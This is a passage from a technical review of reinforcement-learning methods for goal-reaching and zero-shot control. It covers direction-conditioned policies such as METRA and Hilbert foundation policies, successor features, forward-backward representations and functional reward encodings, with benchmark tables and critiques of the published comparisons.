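The inequality shows that the objectives differ, not that goal rewards are easier to optimise. Lawrence and Mesbah also argue that, for linear systems with Gaussian noise, the best goal-oriented policy strictly outperforms any linear-quadratic regulator, the standard controller for quadratic costs. However, they measure performance by the goal score, which that policy maximises by definition. The advantage also disappears if, for example, the next state is $x + u$ plus noise and the quadratic cost does not penalise the control $u$, because $u = -x$ is then optimal under both objectives.

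Lawrence and Mesbah first tested whether a policy could swing a double pendulum up from rest and balance it. Training used a perfect model of the pendulum and no noise. They trained policies over 75 time steps with each objective and two optimisers, Adam and SOAP. Only policies trained on the goal objective with SOAP balanced the pendulum consistently. Those trained on the quadratic cost with SOAP balanced it briefly, and Adam was not good enough with either objective. However, the goal reward was dense, a bell curve so wide that a pendulum hanging straight down still earned about 2% of the maximum and any movement towards upright earned more. The result therefore favours one shape of dense reward over another, and does not show that a 0-or-1 reward would have worked.

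The second test was a simulated chemical reactor with a partially specified goal: the agent had to bring the concentration of one substance to a set value. Two reaction parameters were uncertain and the measurements were noisy. Lawrence and Mesbah trained agents with each type of reward in three settings, ranging from one fixed set of parameters with full observation to a new random set in every episode. They evaluated all six agents on 1,000 episodes with random parameters. The goal-reward agents improved as their training included more of the uncertainty, while the quadratic-cost agents performed about the same in every setting. Agents were scored on time spent near the target, weighted by a bell curve, which closely resembled what the goal-reward agents had trained to maximise.

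An earlier study largely avoids this measurement problem. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared dense rewards with a reward of −1 per step until arrival, which trains agents to arrive in minimum time, on reaching tasks with simulated and industrial robot arms. Agents learned faster with dense rewards, but the minimum-time agents ended up with better policies, even when scored by the dense reward.

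## Moving in a direction instead of towards a target

The success-state construction can express an instruction such as "keep pushing the cube to the left", but it requires new training for each reward function. A direction-conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ takes a direction $z$ instead of a goal as input. It is trained on many directions, and the user chooses one after training.

The direction is a vector in a learned latent space. A network $\phi$ maps each state to a point in this space, and the policy earns reward for moving along the vector. The change in state that a vector represents depends on how $\phi$ arranges the states.

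### A manager that sets directions

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, split an agent into two networks. The Manager outputs a unit vector in a space that it learns, and the Worker chooses the actions. Besides the ordinary reward from the environment, the Worker gets

$$r_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\big(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\big),$$

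where $s_t$ is the current position in the Manager's space, $g_{t-i}$ is the direction the Manager set $i$ steps ago, and $c$ is 10. Each term is 1 if the agent has since moved exactly that way and −1 if it has moved the opposite way. The Manager learns from the environment's reward alone. When the return is better than expected, training turns its direction towards the movement that followed, and otherwise away from it.

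Vezhnevets and colleagues preferred directions to absolute targets because a Worker can shift the state in some direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary location. The same direction can also be useful in many places. When they held one direction fixed for a whole episode of the submarine game Seaquest, the Worker swam up for air. A version in which the Manager set absolute targets, with only the Worker's reward changed to match, did significantly worse.

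This reward doesn't depend on distance, so a tiny shift in the right direction gets the same reward as a large one. The Manager's space also has no fixed relation to time or physical distance, so a person would have trouble choosing a direction in it.

### METRA

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, gave the latent space a scale based on travel time, the smallest number of steps between two states. Their agent starts with no data and no task rewards, and repeats three steps:

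1. Draw a random direction $z$ and follow the policy for an episode.
2. Adjust $\phi$ so that the recorded movements line up better with their directions, while keeping every single step at most one unit long: $\lVert\phi(s') - \phi(s)\rVert \le 1$.
3. Train the policy with the reward $(\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z$.

The limit in step 2 means two states can't be further apart in the latent space than the number of steps between them. $\phi$ therefore can't raise the reward just by stretching the space, and a high reward requires reaching a state many steps away. The latent space also has few dimensions, and $\phi$ uses them for whatever takes longest to change. For a simulated ant with a 29-dimensional state and a two-dimensional latent space, the arrows came to represent running in different directions, and most leg poses had no corresponding arrow.

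Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods. METRA was the only one that learned to move the Quadruped and a humanoid around using only camera images. It can also reach a goal state by following the direction from $\phi(s)$ to $\phi(g)$. On five goal-reaching tasks, it beat LEXA, which trains a dedicated goal-conditioned policy on data from an exploring agent.

### Hilbert foundation policies

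METRA has to collect new experience as it learns. Hilbert foundation policies, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, learn from a fixed dataset by training the embedding first and the policy second. A Hilbert space is a vector space with an inner product, and in practice they used ordinary Euclidean space with 32 or 50 dimensions. The aim is an embedding in which distance equals travel time:

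$$d^*(s, g) = \lVert \phi(s) - \phi(g) \rVert,$$

where $d^*(s,g)$ is the smallest number of steps from $s$ to $g$. With a reward of −1 per step until arrival, the best possible goal-conditioned value is $-d^*(s,g)$. Park and colleagues therefore train an ordinary goal-conditioned value function, but force it to have the form $-\lVert\phi(s) - \phi(g)\rVert$. For AntMaze and a set of kitchen tasks, the procedure works as follows.

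1. Draw a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, and a goal $g$ that is either a later state from the same trajectory (62.5% of the time) or a random state from the dataset.
2. Move the distance from $s$ to $g$ towards 1 plus $\gamma$ times the distance from $s'$ to $g$. The loss penalises distances that are too long more than distances that are too short, so the embedding leans towards the fastest recorded routes.
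3. Once the embedding has converged, draw a recorded step and a random unit vector $z$, and compute the reward $\langle \phi(s') - \phi(s),\, z\rangle$.
4. Train $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ on these rewards with a standard offline algorithm.

Suppose a robot can move one unit per step in any direction on an open floor, and the embedding is a map of the floor. From the origin, a goal at $(3, 4)$ is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ steps away, and its direction is $(3,4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8)$. A step straight towards the goal earns a reward of $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$, and a step along the first axis earns 0.6. The robot recomputes the direction after every step because it would otherwise run past the goal.

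The direction $(1, 0)$ expresses the goal "as far as possible along the first axis". The robot gets a reward of 1 for each step in that direction and keeps going until it meets a wall. Specifying this goal doesn't require choosing an endpoint or knowing where the wall is.

If $x_t$ is the robot's position along the arrow, its return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (x_{t+1} - x_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t x_{t+1} \;-\; x_0.$$

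The policy therefore maximises its discounted average position along the arrow. On the open floor the robot reaches the far wall, but a dead end can stop it early. Suppose that to get out, it has to go back eight units and then forward eleven. This detour has a return of −2.7 at $\gamma = 0.9$, so the robot stays in the dead end, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ the return is 1.9 and it leaves. A direction can express an extremal objective, but how far the robot gets depends on the discount used in training.

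For tasks defined by a reward, Park and colleagues got better results when they measured each state's displacement from the dataset average instead of from the previous state. By the identity above, the two versions rank policies identically for any given direction and starting state, as long as episodes don't end. The improvement must therefore come from easier learning or from a better choice of direction for each task.

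### When following the arrow reaches the goal

Park and colleagues proved that a direction-conditioned policy can also be an optimal goal-reaching policy. Let $\varepsilon_e$ be the largest error in the embedding, meaning the largest gap between travel time and latent distance for any pair of states. Let $\varepsilon_d$ be the largest distance between the ideal next point, one unit straight towards the goal, and the point that the policy actually reaches. In a deterministic world, if

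$$4\varepsilon_e + \varepsilon_d < 1,$$

then following the arrow to the goal takes the fewest possible steps. The proof shows that after each step, the remaining travel time differs from the ideal, $d^*(s,g) - 1$, by at most $4\varepsilon_e + \varepsilon_d$. Both are whole numbers, so a difference smaller than 1 must be 0.

The condition requires the embedding to be accurate to within a quarter of a step for every pair of states, but the discount used in training rules this out. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value for AntMaze, even a perfectly trained embedding would give a distance of 63 for states 100 steps apart, 95 for 300 steps and 99 for 500. The error would exceed a quarter of a step for any pair more than seven steps apart. The theorem is also about a policy that picks the next state with the highest immediate reward, whereas the trained policy maximises a discounted total. The theorem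 therefore explains why arrows can lead to goals, but it doesn't guarantee success in the experiments. In one maze, Park and colleagues found that agents using embeddings with smaller errors generally reached goals more often.

### Ledges, luck and junctions

One-way transitions cause the most obvious errors. Suppose a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs nine to walk back up a ramp. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that no symmetric distance can represent these travel times exactly, because it has the same value in both directions. The best compromise here is 5, which is off by four steps in each direction. METRA's constraint would keep the distance at 1 or less, so the top of the ledge would look close even from below. Park and colleagues expect their method to perform poorly where gravity plays a significant role.

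Chance causes a different error. The embedding's distances tend to reflect the fastest recorded routes, which is right if those routes came from good choices. But if a puck once reached a distant spot through a lucky bounce, the embedding may place that spot nearby, and the arrow will then point towards a route that usually fails.

Some worlds have no exact embedding even though every move is certain and reversible. Take a T-junction one step from each of three dead ends, A, B and C, which are two steps from one another. The junction would have to lie halfway between A and B and also halfway between A and C, which would put B and C at the same point although they are two steps apart. Spacing the dead ends evenly around the junction makes them 1.73 units apart instead of 2, and this error is too large for the theorem. The arrows still point the right way, however. From A, the arrow to B points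 mostly towards the junction, and from there it points straight at B.

### Arrows that match no useful property

An accurate embedding can still lack the direction a user wants. Suppose a corridor runs ten steps east, turns, and runs ten steps back west behind a wall. An embedding based on travel time represents the corridor as a straight line, so the direction that corresponds to east in the first half corresponds to west in the second, and no direction corresponds to east throughout. Regression can find the direction that best fits a reward, but the best fit may still be poor.

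METRA can have this trouble when the state has many variables. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports that METRA failed on a simulated humanoid unless it was given extra unlabelled data or a restricted set of variables to focus on. Restricting the variables requires the designer to choose them, which learned directions were supposed to make unnecessary.

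The reward also favours speed. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) points out that METRA's skills move through the state space as fast as possible, which may not be desirable. A unit vector specifies a direction but not a speed, so a user can't use one to ask for the cube to be pushed left gently.

Rewarding movement in a direction also works poorly for repetitive behaviour. Without discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to the net displacement in the chosen direction, so a robot that trots round a track and returns to its start gets zero total reward. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) describes an attempt to train METRA on recorded motions in which the reward fell to zero for this reason. *Periodic Skill Discovery* (2025) instead places states on a circle, which lets the user control how long each cycle takes. Combining it with METRA gives control over both the direction and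 the period.

### Reaching goals in AntMaze and Kitchen

Park and colleagues tested whether a policy trained to move in a given direction could reach goals about as well as policies trained specifically to reach them. They used four AntMaze datasets and four Kitchen datasets. Two of the AntMaze datasets come from an "ultra" maze twice the size of the large one. In the Kitchen datasets, a robot arm has to complete four subtasks, such as moving a kettle, and two of these datasets contain only camera images.

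They also tried midpoint planning, which replaces a distant goal with a nearer one. The planner searches 50,000 recorded states for the state $w$ that minimises the larger of two latent distances, from the robot to $w$ and from $w$ to the goal. It then repeats the search with $w$ as the goal. After three rounds, the robot heads for a point about an eighth of the way to the original goal. Directions to nearby points are less affected by errors in the embedding.

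The table gives the success rate in percent for AntMaze and the percentage of subtasks completed for Kitchen, averaged over eight training runs. GC-BC imitates recorded actions. GC-CQL and GC-IQL are goal-conditioned versions of standard offline algorithms.

| Dataset | GC-BC | GC-CQL | GC-IQL | Arrows | Arrows with midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze large, diverse | 15.0 | 36.2 | 56.0 | 46.0 | 64.5 |
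| AntMaze large, play | 12.0 | 32.0 | 56.0 | 49.0 | 58.8 |
| AntMaze ultra, diverse | 30.5 | 14.2 | 40.8 | 21.2 | 59.2 |
| AntMaze ultra, play | 26.5 | 16.5 | 41.8 | 22.2 | 50.8 |
| Kitchen, partial | 52.7 | 31.2 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 59.7 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 58.8 | 15.7 | 59.5 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| Kitchen images, partial | 63.2 | – | 63.6 | 59.9 | 52.1 |
| Kitchen images, mixed | 57.5 | – | 52.9 | 55.9 | 54.1 |

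Without planning, arrows averaged 35% in the mazes and GC-IQL averaged 49%. Midpoints raised the arrows' average to 58%, with the largest gains in the ultra maze, where goals are furthest away. GC-IQL had no planner, although its values could also have served as distances for one, so its 49% isn't quite comparable with the 58%. In Kitchen, arrows and GC-IQL scored about the same, at 59% and 58%, and midpoints lowered the arrows' score to 54%.

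Policies given arrows did far better than other policies that weren't trained only to reach goals. Forward-backward representations, for example, scored zero in all four mazes. Arrows also beat substitute goals on many reward tasks, and together these results make a good case for arrows as a general-purpose command. But the experiments measure goal-reaching and total reward, not how well the robot follows an instruction to keep moving in one direction.

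Park and colleagues also used a second policy to choose directions for the first, as in FeUdal Networks. They compared this method with OPAL, which learns skills by imitating stretches of recorded behaviour. Across six AntMaze and Kitchen datasets, their method averaged 51.3 and OPAL averaged 45.7. The whole advantage came from the two ultra-maze datasets, where their method scored about twice as high as OPAL. On the other four, it was level or behind.

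### Planning with graphs

In *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2025) kept the same embedding and displacement reward but replaced midpoints with a search for the shortest path. They grouped recorded states into clusters spaced evenly in travel time, connected nearby clusters, and had the policy head for one cluster after another along the shortest path. They left out states from inefficient stretches, where the recorded robot had strayed from the direction in which it was making progress. On the task that depended most on joining pieces of different trajectories, their method scored 88.3, against 1.0 for the best earlier method. Most of that improvement probably comes from the graph, since earlier work already used directions.

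Boock, Akgül and colleagues (2026), in *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies*, tried to correct the symmetric distances. Their method, IEL, learns an axis $\omega(g)$ for every goal $g$. A move from $s$ to $t$ on the way to $g$ then costs

$$\lVert\phi(t) - \phi(s)\rVert \cdot e^{\beta(1 - \cos\xi)},$$

where $\xi$ is the angle between the move and the goal's axis. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives back the symmetric distance. Boock and colleagues reran the original method and averaged eight training runs for each entry:

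| AntMaze dataset | Original, midpoints | IEL, midpoints | IEL, symmetric graph | IEL, directed graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, play | 54.5 | 59.2 | 63.0 | 62.8 |
| Ultra, diverse | 39.8 | 52.5 | 62.5 | 79.0 |
| Ultra, play | 56.0 | 55.8 | 65.2 | 73.8 |

On the fourth dataset, large-diverse, the directed graph scored 71.8. The 39.8 in the middle row is well below the 59.2 that Park and colleagues had reported for the same method, so the improvement there may be closer to 20 points than 39.

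Boock and colleagues conclude that directional distances are essential for planning over several stages. The extra factor does help in the ultra maze, but the results don't show that it captures one-way transitions. With $\beta = 0.1$, the distances assigned to a move and its reverse can differ by at most 22%. The ledge, where the way back takes nine times as long, would need a far larger difference. The factor may instead help by discouraging moves that lead away from the goal.

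### Moving to a new maze

All these methods learn travel times in one layout, and a new wall changes those times. Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban (2026), in *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation*, argue that Hilbert policies memorise the layout they trained on. The policy may leave the commanded direction because a detour in the training maze leads to more reward later, as in the dead-end example, but the same detour may be useless in another layout. In a kitchen, a policy that has only moved the kettle with the microwave door closed may fail when the door is open.

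Abbasfar and colleagues' October 2026 method changes both stages. The new embedding gives similar arrows to movements that need similar actions, wherever they happen. The policy then receives only a summary of the features that affect how the robot moves, which hides most of the layout. They trained on a single maze layout and tested on others, where their method outperformed existing offline goal-conditioned methods.

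These arrows are closer to what a person means by a direction. Abbasfar and colleagues note that an agent that can move in the four compass directions can do any task in AntMaze, whatever the layout. However, the embedding no longer preserves travel times across the whole maze. An arrow towards a distant goal may lead into a wall, so a planner or a second policy has to choose the sequence of arrows.

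## Giving the policy the reward function

A direction is a compact code for a reward function, but it suits only rewards for something like movement in that direction. Other methods train a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ in which the vector $z$ can represent a much wider range of rewards. The user labels some states with rewards, a formula or a network turns the labels into $z$, and the policy acts on $z$ without further training. The same policy can therefore take a goal, a region, a direction or a quantity to maximise, each encoded as $z$. The methods differ in how they compute $z$ and which rewards they can distinguish, but all of them assume an additive objective.

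### Successor features

Suppose two numbers describe each state of a legged robot, its forward speed and its height. Such numbers are called features, written $\varphi(s)$. The successor features of a policy are the discounted totals that it will accumulate:

$$\psi^\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \varphi(s_{t+1})\Big].$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s) = \varphi(s)^\top z$, then the return is the same weighted sum of the feature totals, $\psi^\top z$. Suppose running in a crouch accumulates 30 units of speed and 5 of height, while hopping accumulates 10 and 20. The reward "twice the speed minus the height" has $z = (2, -1)$, so running has a return of 55 and hopping has a return of 0. The reward "height" has $z = (0, 1)$, so hopping is better, with a return of 20 compared with 5 for running.

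Zero-shot methods train a policy for every $z$ by drawing vectors at random and treating $\varphi(s)^\top z$ as the reward. When the user later supplies states labelled with rewards, linear regression finds the $z$ for which $\varphi(s)^\top z$ is closest to the labels. If the fit is exact and training has converged, the policy for that $z$ is optimal.

The features determine which rewards the weights can express. No weighting of speed and height can express "stay at a height of 1", because a multiple of the height is always largest at one extreme. Adding the square of the height as a third feature solves this. The reward $-(h-1)^2$ equals $2h - h^2 - 1$, so a weight of 2 on the height and −1 on its square expresses it, apart from a constant that doesn't change which policy is best.

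Touati and colleagues found the same problem in a maze, where the features learned by several methods added little to the agent's coordinates $(x, y)$. A reward of the form $ax + by$ is highest at the edge of the maze, so it can send the agent in a direction but can't make it stop at a chosen spot in the middle.

A few well-chosen features can still be enough. If twelve rooms sit around a circular corridor, numbered like a clock face, one yes-or-no feature per room would require twelve features. Touati and colleagues point out that two features, the cosine and sine of the position's angle, are enough to reach any position on such a ring. For a goal in room 3, regression produces a reward that peaks at room 3 and falls steadily to its lowest value at room 9, so the agent takes the shorter way round. The sine and cosine are examples of Laplacian eigenfunctions, features that change as little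 as possible from one recorded state to the next while remaining distinct from one another.

### Forward-backward representations

Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, remove the need to choose features beforehand. They approximate the successor measure by a product of two networks,

$$M^{\pi_z}(s, a, \mathrm{d}s') \approx F(s, a, z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(\mathrm{d}s'),$$

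where $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the training data. The forward map $F$ summarises where the policy $\pi_z$ will go, and the backward map $B$ summarises each state as a destination. A reward function becomes the vector

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\big[r(s)\,B(s)\big],$$

which is the average of $B$ over the data, with each state weighted by its reward. The value of an action is then $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$, and the policy picks the action with the highest value.

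In the earlier puck task, for example, the puck lands in slot 1, in slot 2 or on the floor. Suppose these outcomes are equally frequent in the data and $B$ is one-hot, so that slot 1 becomes $(1,0,0)$, slot 2 $(0,1,0)$ and the floor $(0,0,1)$. Each reward function then becomes a list of its three rewards, each divided by 3. The entries of $F$ are three times the landing probabilities, which cancels the division. Aiming at slot 1 succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise puts the puck on the floor, so its $F$ is $(1.8, 0, 1.2)$.

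| Instruction | Rewards | $z$ | Aim at slot 1 | Aim at slot 2 | Aim at divider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: slot 1 | 1, 0, 0 | (1/3, 0, 0) | **0.6** | 0 | 0.5 |
| Region: either slot | 1, 1, 0 | (1/3, 1/3, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | **1.0** |
| Graded: slot 2 worth nine times slot 1 | 1, 9, 0 | (1/3, 3, 0) | 0.6 | **5.4** | 5.0 |

Each of the three instructions becomes a different vector with a different best throw. The robot now aims at the divider when either slot is acceptable, because it evaluates each throw on both slots at once.

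The region's vector is the sum of the vectors for its two slots. $F$ also takes $z$ as an input and predicts what the policy for the combined vector will do, so this sum avoids the mistake of adding up the values of different policies. In the puck task the extra input makes no difference, since nothing is left to decide after the throw. For a single goal $g$, the user can skip the average and set $z = B(g)$. That gives $(1,0,0)$ for slot 1, which is longer than the vector in the table but ranks the throws the same way.

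Training requires no rewards:

1. Draw a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, a random vector $z$ and an unrelated recorded state $x$.
2. Move the predicted time at $x$, starting from $s$, towards $\gamma$ times the predicted time at $x$ when starting from $s'$ and following $\pi_z$.
3. Raise the predicted time at $s'$, since the robot did arrive there.
4. Move the policy for $z$ towards the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$.

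Every recorded step provides an arrival to learn from, so training doesn't have to wait for the agent to reach some particular goal.

### What a finite vector leaves out

A one-hot map requires one dimension per state, and a continuous world has infinitely many states. In practice, $z$ has perhaps 50 or 100 dimensions, so different rewards can have the same vector.

Suppose the representation for the puck task has only two dimensions, and $B$ maps both slots to $(1,0)$ and the floor to $(0,1)$. The goals "slot 1" and "slot 2" both become $(1/3, 0)$, so the robot must respond to them identically. The product of $F$ and $B$ must also predict the same probability for both slots. For a throw aimed at slot 1, its best prediction is 0.3 for each. For a throw aimed at the divider, it predicts 0.5 for each, so the robot aims there and hits the wanted slot 50% of the time instead of 60%. The robot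 still acts optimally when the goal is the region "either slot".

A reward splits into a part that some weighted sum of the features reproduces and a remainder that has no effect on $z$. The rewards that weighted sums can reproduce are called the span of the features. For example, a reward of 1 for slot 1 is the sum of $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, which is in the span, and the remainder $(0.5, -0.5, 0)$. Touati and colleagues stress that this limit applies to both methods. Forward-backward representations cover every reward in theory, but an exact solution in a continuous world requires infinitely many dimensions. With $d$ dimensions, either method guarantees optimal policies only for a $d$-dimensional family of rewards. Forward-backward representations do have the advantage that the designer can raise $d$ without inventing more features.

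An agent can sometimes succeed even when the reward is outside the span of the features. On the ring, no mixture of one sine and one cosine equals "1 in room 3 and 0 elsewhere", yet the agent still reaches room 3. But if the goal is to reach either room 12 or room 6, the vectors for the two rooms point in opposite directions and cancel, leaving $z = 0$, for which all policies look equally good. Features that work for every one-room goal can therefore fail when the goal includes two rooms.

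Di Ventura and colleagues measured these errors exactly in a four-room grid with 104 positions. With more dimensions, successor features could express more rewards, but learning how the totals vary from task to task became harder. The error in forward-backward representations came from approximating the successor measure as a product of two maps, with no separate error for expressing the reward. This error also shrank with more dimensions, but learning again became harder. Total error was similar across methods, which Di Ventura and colleagues call "no free lunch".

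### Forward-backward representations on exploratory data

Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with ten versions of successor features that differed in how they learned $\varphi$. The 13 tasks involved a point in a maze, a walker, a cheetah and a quadruped. The methods trained without rewards on datasets from three exploring agents, with ten training runs per setting. For each task, they then received 10,000 states labelled with rewards, except in the maze, where they received the goal itself. Offline TD3, trained on the same data with each task's true reward, served as the reference.

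Forward-backward representations reached 81% of TD3's performance on average, and 85% with data collected by the exploration method RND. Successor features built on Laplacian eigenfunctions came second at 74%, and no other kind of feature was consistently good. The percentages measure how much performance an agent loses by not knowing the task during training. They are a weaker guide to absolute performance, since TD3 itself did very badly on Quadruped with one of the datasets. All the environments were deterministic.

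The result also depends on broad data. Jeen and colleagues found that with small or narrow datasets, forward-backward representations overestimate the value of actions that the data doesn't contain. When they removed every leftward action from maze data, the agent reached neither of two goals, although the remaining data contained enough information to reach both. Their fix lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions for all $z$ at once. On datasets of 100,000 transitions, this raised the average score from 99 to 148, and the agent did better than a comparable offline algorithm that was given the task. On D4RL's walking and running data, which mostly come from agents pursuing one task, the original method reached 10% of that algorithm's score. The corrected method scored almost seven times as high as the original, but still lower than the offline algorithm.

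*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen's thesis, adds noise to the walker's observations. The agent misidentifies the task when the noisy observations go into $B$, and its own state when they go into $F$ and the policy. The thesis proposes giving these networks a memory of recent observations and actions.

### Functional reward encoding

*Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses a network to turn the reward into a vector. An encoder takes an unordered set of 32 states and their rewards and outputs $z$. A decoder takes $z$ and a different state, and is trained to predict that state's reward. Training also penalises the encoder for putting too much information into $z$, which pushes it to describe the general shape of the reward instead of memorising the 32 examples.

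Both networks learn from made-up rewards, which come in equal shares from three families:

- **Goals**, with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a state chosen from the data.
- **Random linear functions** of the state, most of which depend on only a few variables.
- **Small random neural networks**, which produce more irregular rewards.

Once the encoder has converged, Frans and colleagues freeze it and train the policy with implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm that avoids evaluating actions that are not in the dataset. The encoder turns each training reward function into $z$, and the policy learns to maximise that reward when given $z$.

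The method doesn't require rewards to be linear in any features. How well it handles a new reward depends on how closely that reward resembles the ones in training, and no theorem guarantees a good policy for one that doesn't resemble them. Thirty-two examples can also miss a sparse reward. If the reward is nonzero in only 1% of the recorded states, an encoder given 32 random states will receive only zeros 72% of the time. For goal rewards, Frans and colleagues always included the goal among the 32 states.

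### Generality against goal reaching

Frans and colleagues compared the three methods with GC-IQL, a goal-conditioned version of implicit Q-learning. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Functional encoding | Forward-backward | Successor features | GC-IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze: reach goals | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 40.0 |
| AntMaze: move in a direction | 55.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | – |
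| AntMaze: walk in a loop | 67.2 | 46.6 | 13.6 | – |
| AntMaze: go to the edges | 60.0 | 23.5 | 2.2 | – |
| AntMaze: follow the central corridor | 64.4 | 70.3 | 39.4 | – |
| Walker: reach goals | 94 | 58 | 100 | 92 |
| Cheetah: reach goals | 58 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Walker: velocity | 34 | 64 | 38 | – |
| Cheetah: velocity | 20 | 51 | 25 | – |
| Kitchen: seven subtasks | 66 | 3 | 1 | 59 |

The dashes mean that Frans and colleagues didn't test GC-IQL on tasks without a goal state. Substitute goals would have filled in these entries, and such goals sometimes did well on ExORL.

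No method scored highest on every task. GC-IQL scored 100 on the cheetah's goals against 58 for functional encoding, so a method specialized for reaching goals can be much better at it. But functional encoding did about as well as GC-IQL on the walker's goals, and slightly better in AntMaze and Kitchen. Forward-backward representations scored highest on velocity, about twice as high as functional encoding, even though functional encoding's encoder received the robot's speed as an extra input. The path scores varied too much between training runs for the differences on the loop and the central corridor to mean much.

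The forward-backward method's score of zero on AntMaze goals may partly reflect its learning algorithm and inputs. It ran on separate code with a different learning algorithm, one without implicit Q-learning's protection against unrecorded actions. Frans and colleagues also sorted the ant's coordinates into 32 bins per axis for the other agents, but not for the forward-backward and successor-feature agents. These two did have far more reward labels, 5,120 against 32. The forward-backward agent hadn't simply failed to learn to walk, because it walked through the same maze when the task was to follow a path. Its weakness on goals is probably real, since Park and colleagues also measured zeros for the method in their mazes.

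### Which rewards to train on

A cleaner test of the trade-off keeps the method fixed and changes only its training rewards. Frans and colleagues did this in AntMaze, with the same total amount of training for every agent:

| Training rewards | Goals | Directions | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 66.0 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Linear functions only | 6.0 | 55.5 | 50.5 |
| Random networks only | 24.0 | −6.6 | 65.4 |
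| Goals and linear functions | 54.0 | 67.1 | 55.8 |
| All three | 48.8 | 55.2 | 63.8 |

The agent that trained only on goals was the best at reaching them, scoring 66.0 to GC-IQL's 40.0, so encoding goals as reward functions did no harm here. The all-three agent scored lower on goals because its training was divided among more kinds of reward. It practised only a third as many goals, so longer training might recover some of the loss, but it gained almost 50 points on directions and 55 on paths.

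Test scores in the table also closely follow the training mixture. The reward for moving in a direction is probably linear in the ant's velocity, and every agent that trained on linear functions scored at least 47 on this task, while no other agent scored above 7. Frans and colleagues describe their mixture as somewhat ad hoc and say it is unclear whether any mixture is best in general.

Successor features and forward-backward representations also need training rewards, although their designers rarely treat this as an important choice. The usual practice is to draw $z$ uniformly from all directions. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that most such vectors describe rewards on which all feasible behaviours score nearly the same. For random vectors of length 1, they prove that the variance in return between policies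 averages

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ measure how much achievable behaviour varies along each direction of the feature space. If behaviour varies in only five directions, by 1 in each, the average is 0.1 with 50 dimensions and 0.005 with 1,000. Using longer vectors would cancel the factor $1/d$, but it would also amplify any errors in the value estimates, so the useful signal would still be small relative to the noise.

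Bendib and colleagues instead base the training vectors on behaviour in the dataset. They cut random stretches from recorded trajectories, add up the discounted features along each one, and scale the result to length 1. They then fit a probability distribution to these vectors and draw new ones from it. This improved performance by 20% on average across the walker, cheetah and quadruped, with gains in 13 of 15 comparisons and no clear change in the other two. With uniform sampling, scores dropped sharply beyond about 100 dimensions, and the cheetah and walker agents failed almost completely at 750 and 1,000. Sampling from behaviour kept scores fairly stable up to 1,000 dimensions. Mixing in some uniform vectors generally made the results worse.

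The benchmark favours this approach because its test tasks reward recognisable behaviours, such as walking and flipping, which the data is likely to contain. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that their method may neglect feasible behaviours that are rare in the data, and that it can't help with rewards outside the span of the features. Jeen and colleagues had found the opposite in a related setting, where the average score fell from 148 to 108 when they took the vectors for their penalty on unrecorded actions only from states in a small dataset. Data can guide the choice of tasks well if it covers the relevant behaviour, but a small dataset may just narrow the choice.

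### Blurred goals

*Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026) examines another problem that sparse rewards cause for methods that find $z$ by regression. In a goal task, fewer than 1% of the labelled transitions may have a nonzero reward. Regression gives a weight to every feature, including irrelevant ones that happen to coincide with those few rewards. This reduces the contrast in estimated reward between the goal and its surroundings, so the policy has a weaker signal to follow.

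Their remedy is a one-line addition to TD-JEPA, a method that learns its features and successor features together. It penalises the sum of the absolute feature values while keeping the length of the feature vector fixed, so that each state activates only a few features strongly. Nakshbandi and colleagues tested it on 65 tasks:

| Benchmark | TD-JEPA | With the sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion and point maze, average return (20 tasks) | 661 | 714 |
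| OGBench, average success (45 tasks) | 38.0% | 48.4% |

The penalty helped in all 13 groups of tasks, and the resulting method had the highest average in nine of them. In the AntMaze groups, the success rate rose by 13 to 18 percentage points. Methods of this family therefore no longer fail almost completely at reaching goals in mazes, but on OGBench, where every task is to reach a goal, more than half of all attempts still fail.

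### A humanoid robot that takes rewards

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, put a forward-backward policy on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, which has 29 controllable joints. They trained it entirely in simulation, varying friction, masses and sensor noise so that it would cope with the real robot. The user can give it three kinds of instruction:

- For a **reward**, $z$ is the average of $B$ over recorded states, weighted by reward.
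- For a **pose**, $z$ is $B$ of that pose.
- For a **motion**, $z$ is the sum of $B$ over the next few poses, and changes as the motion proceeds.

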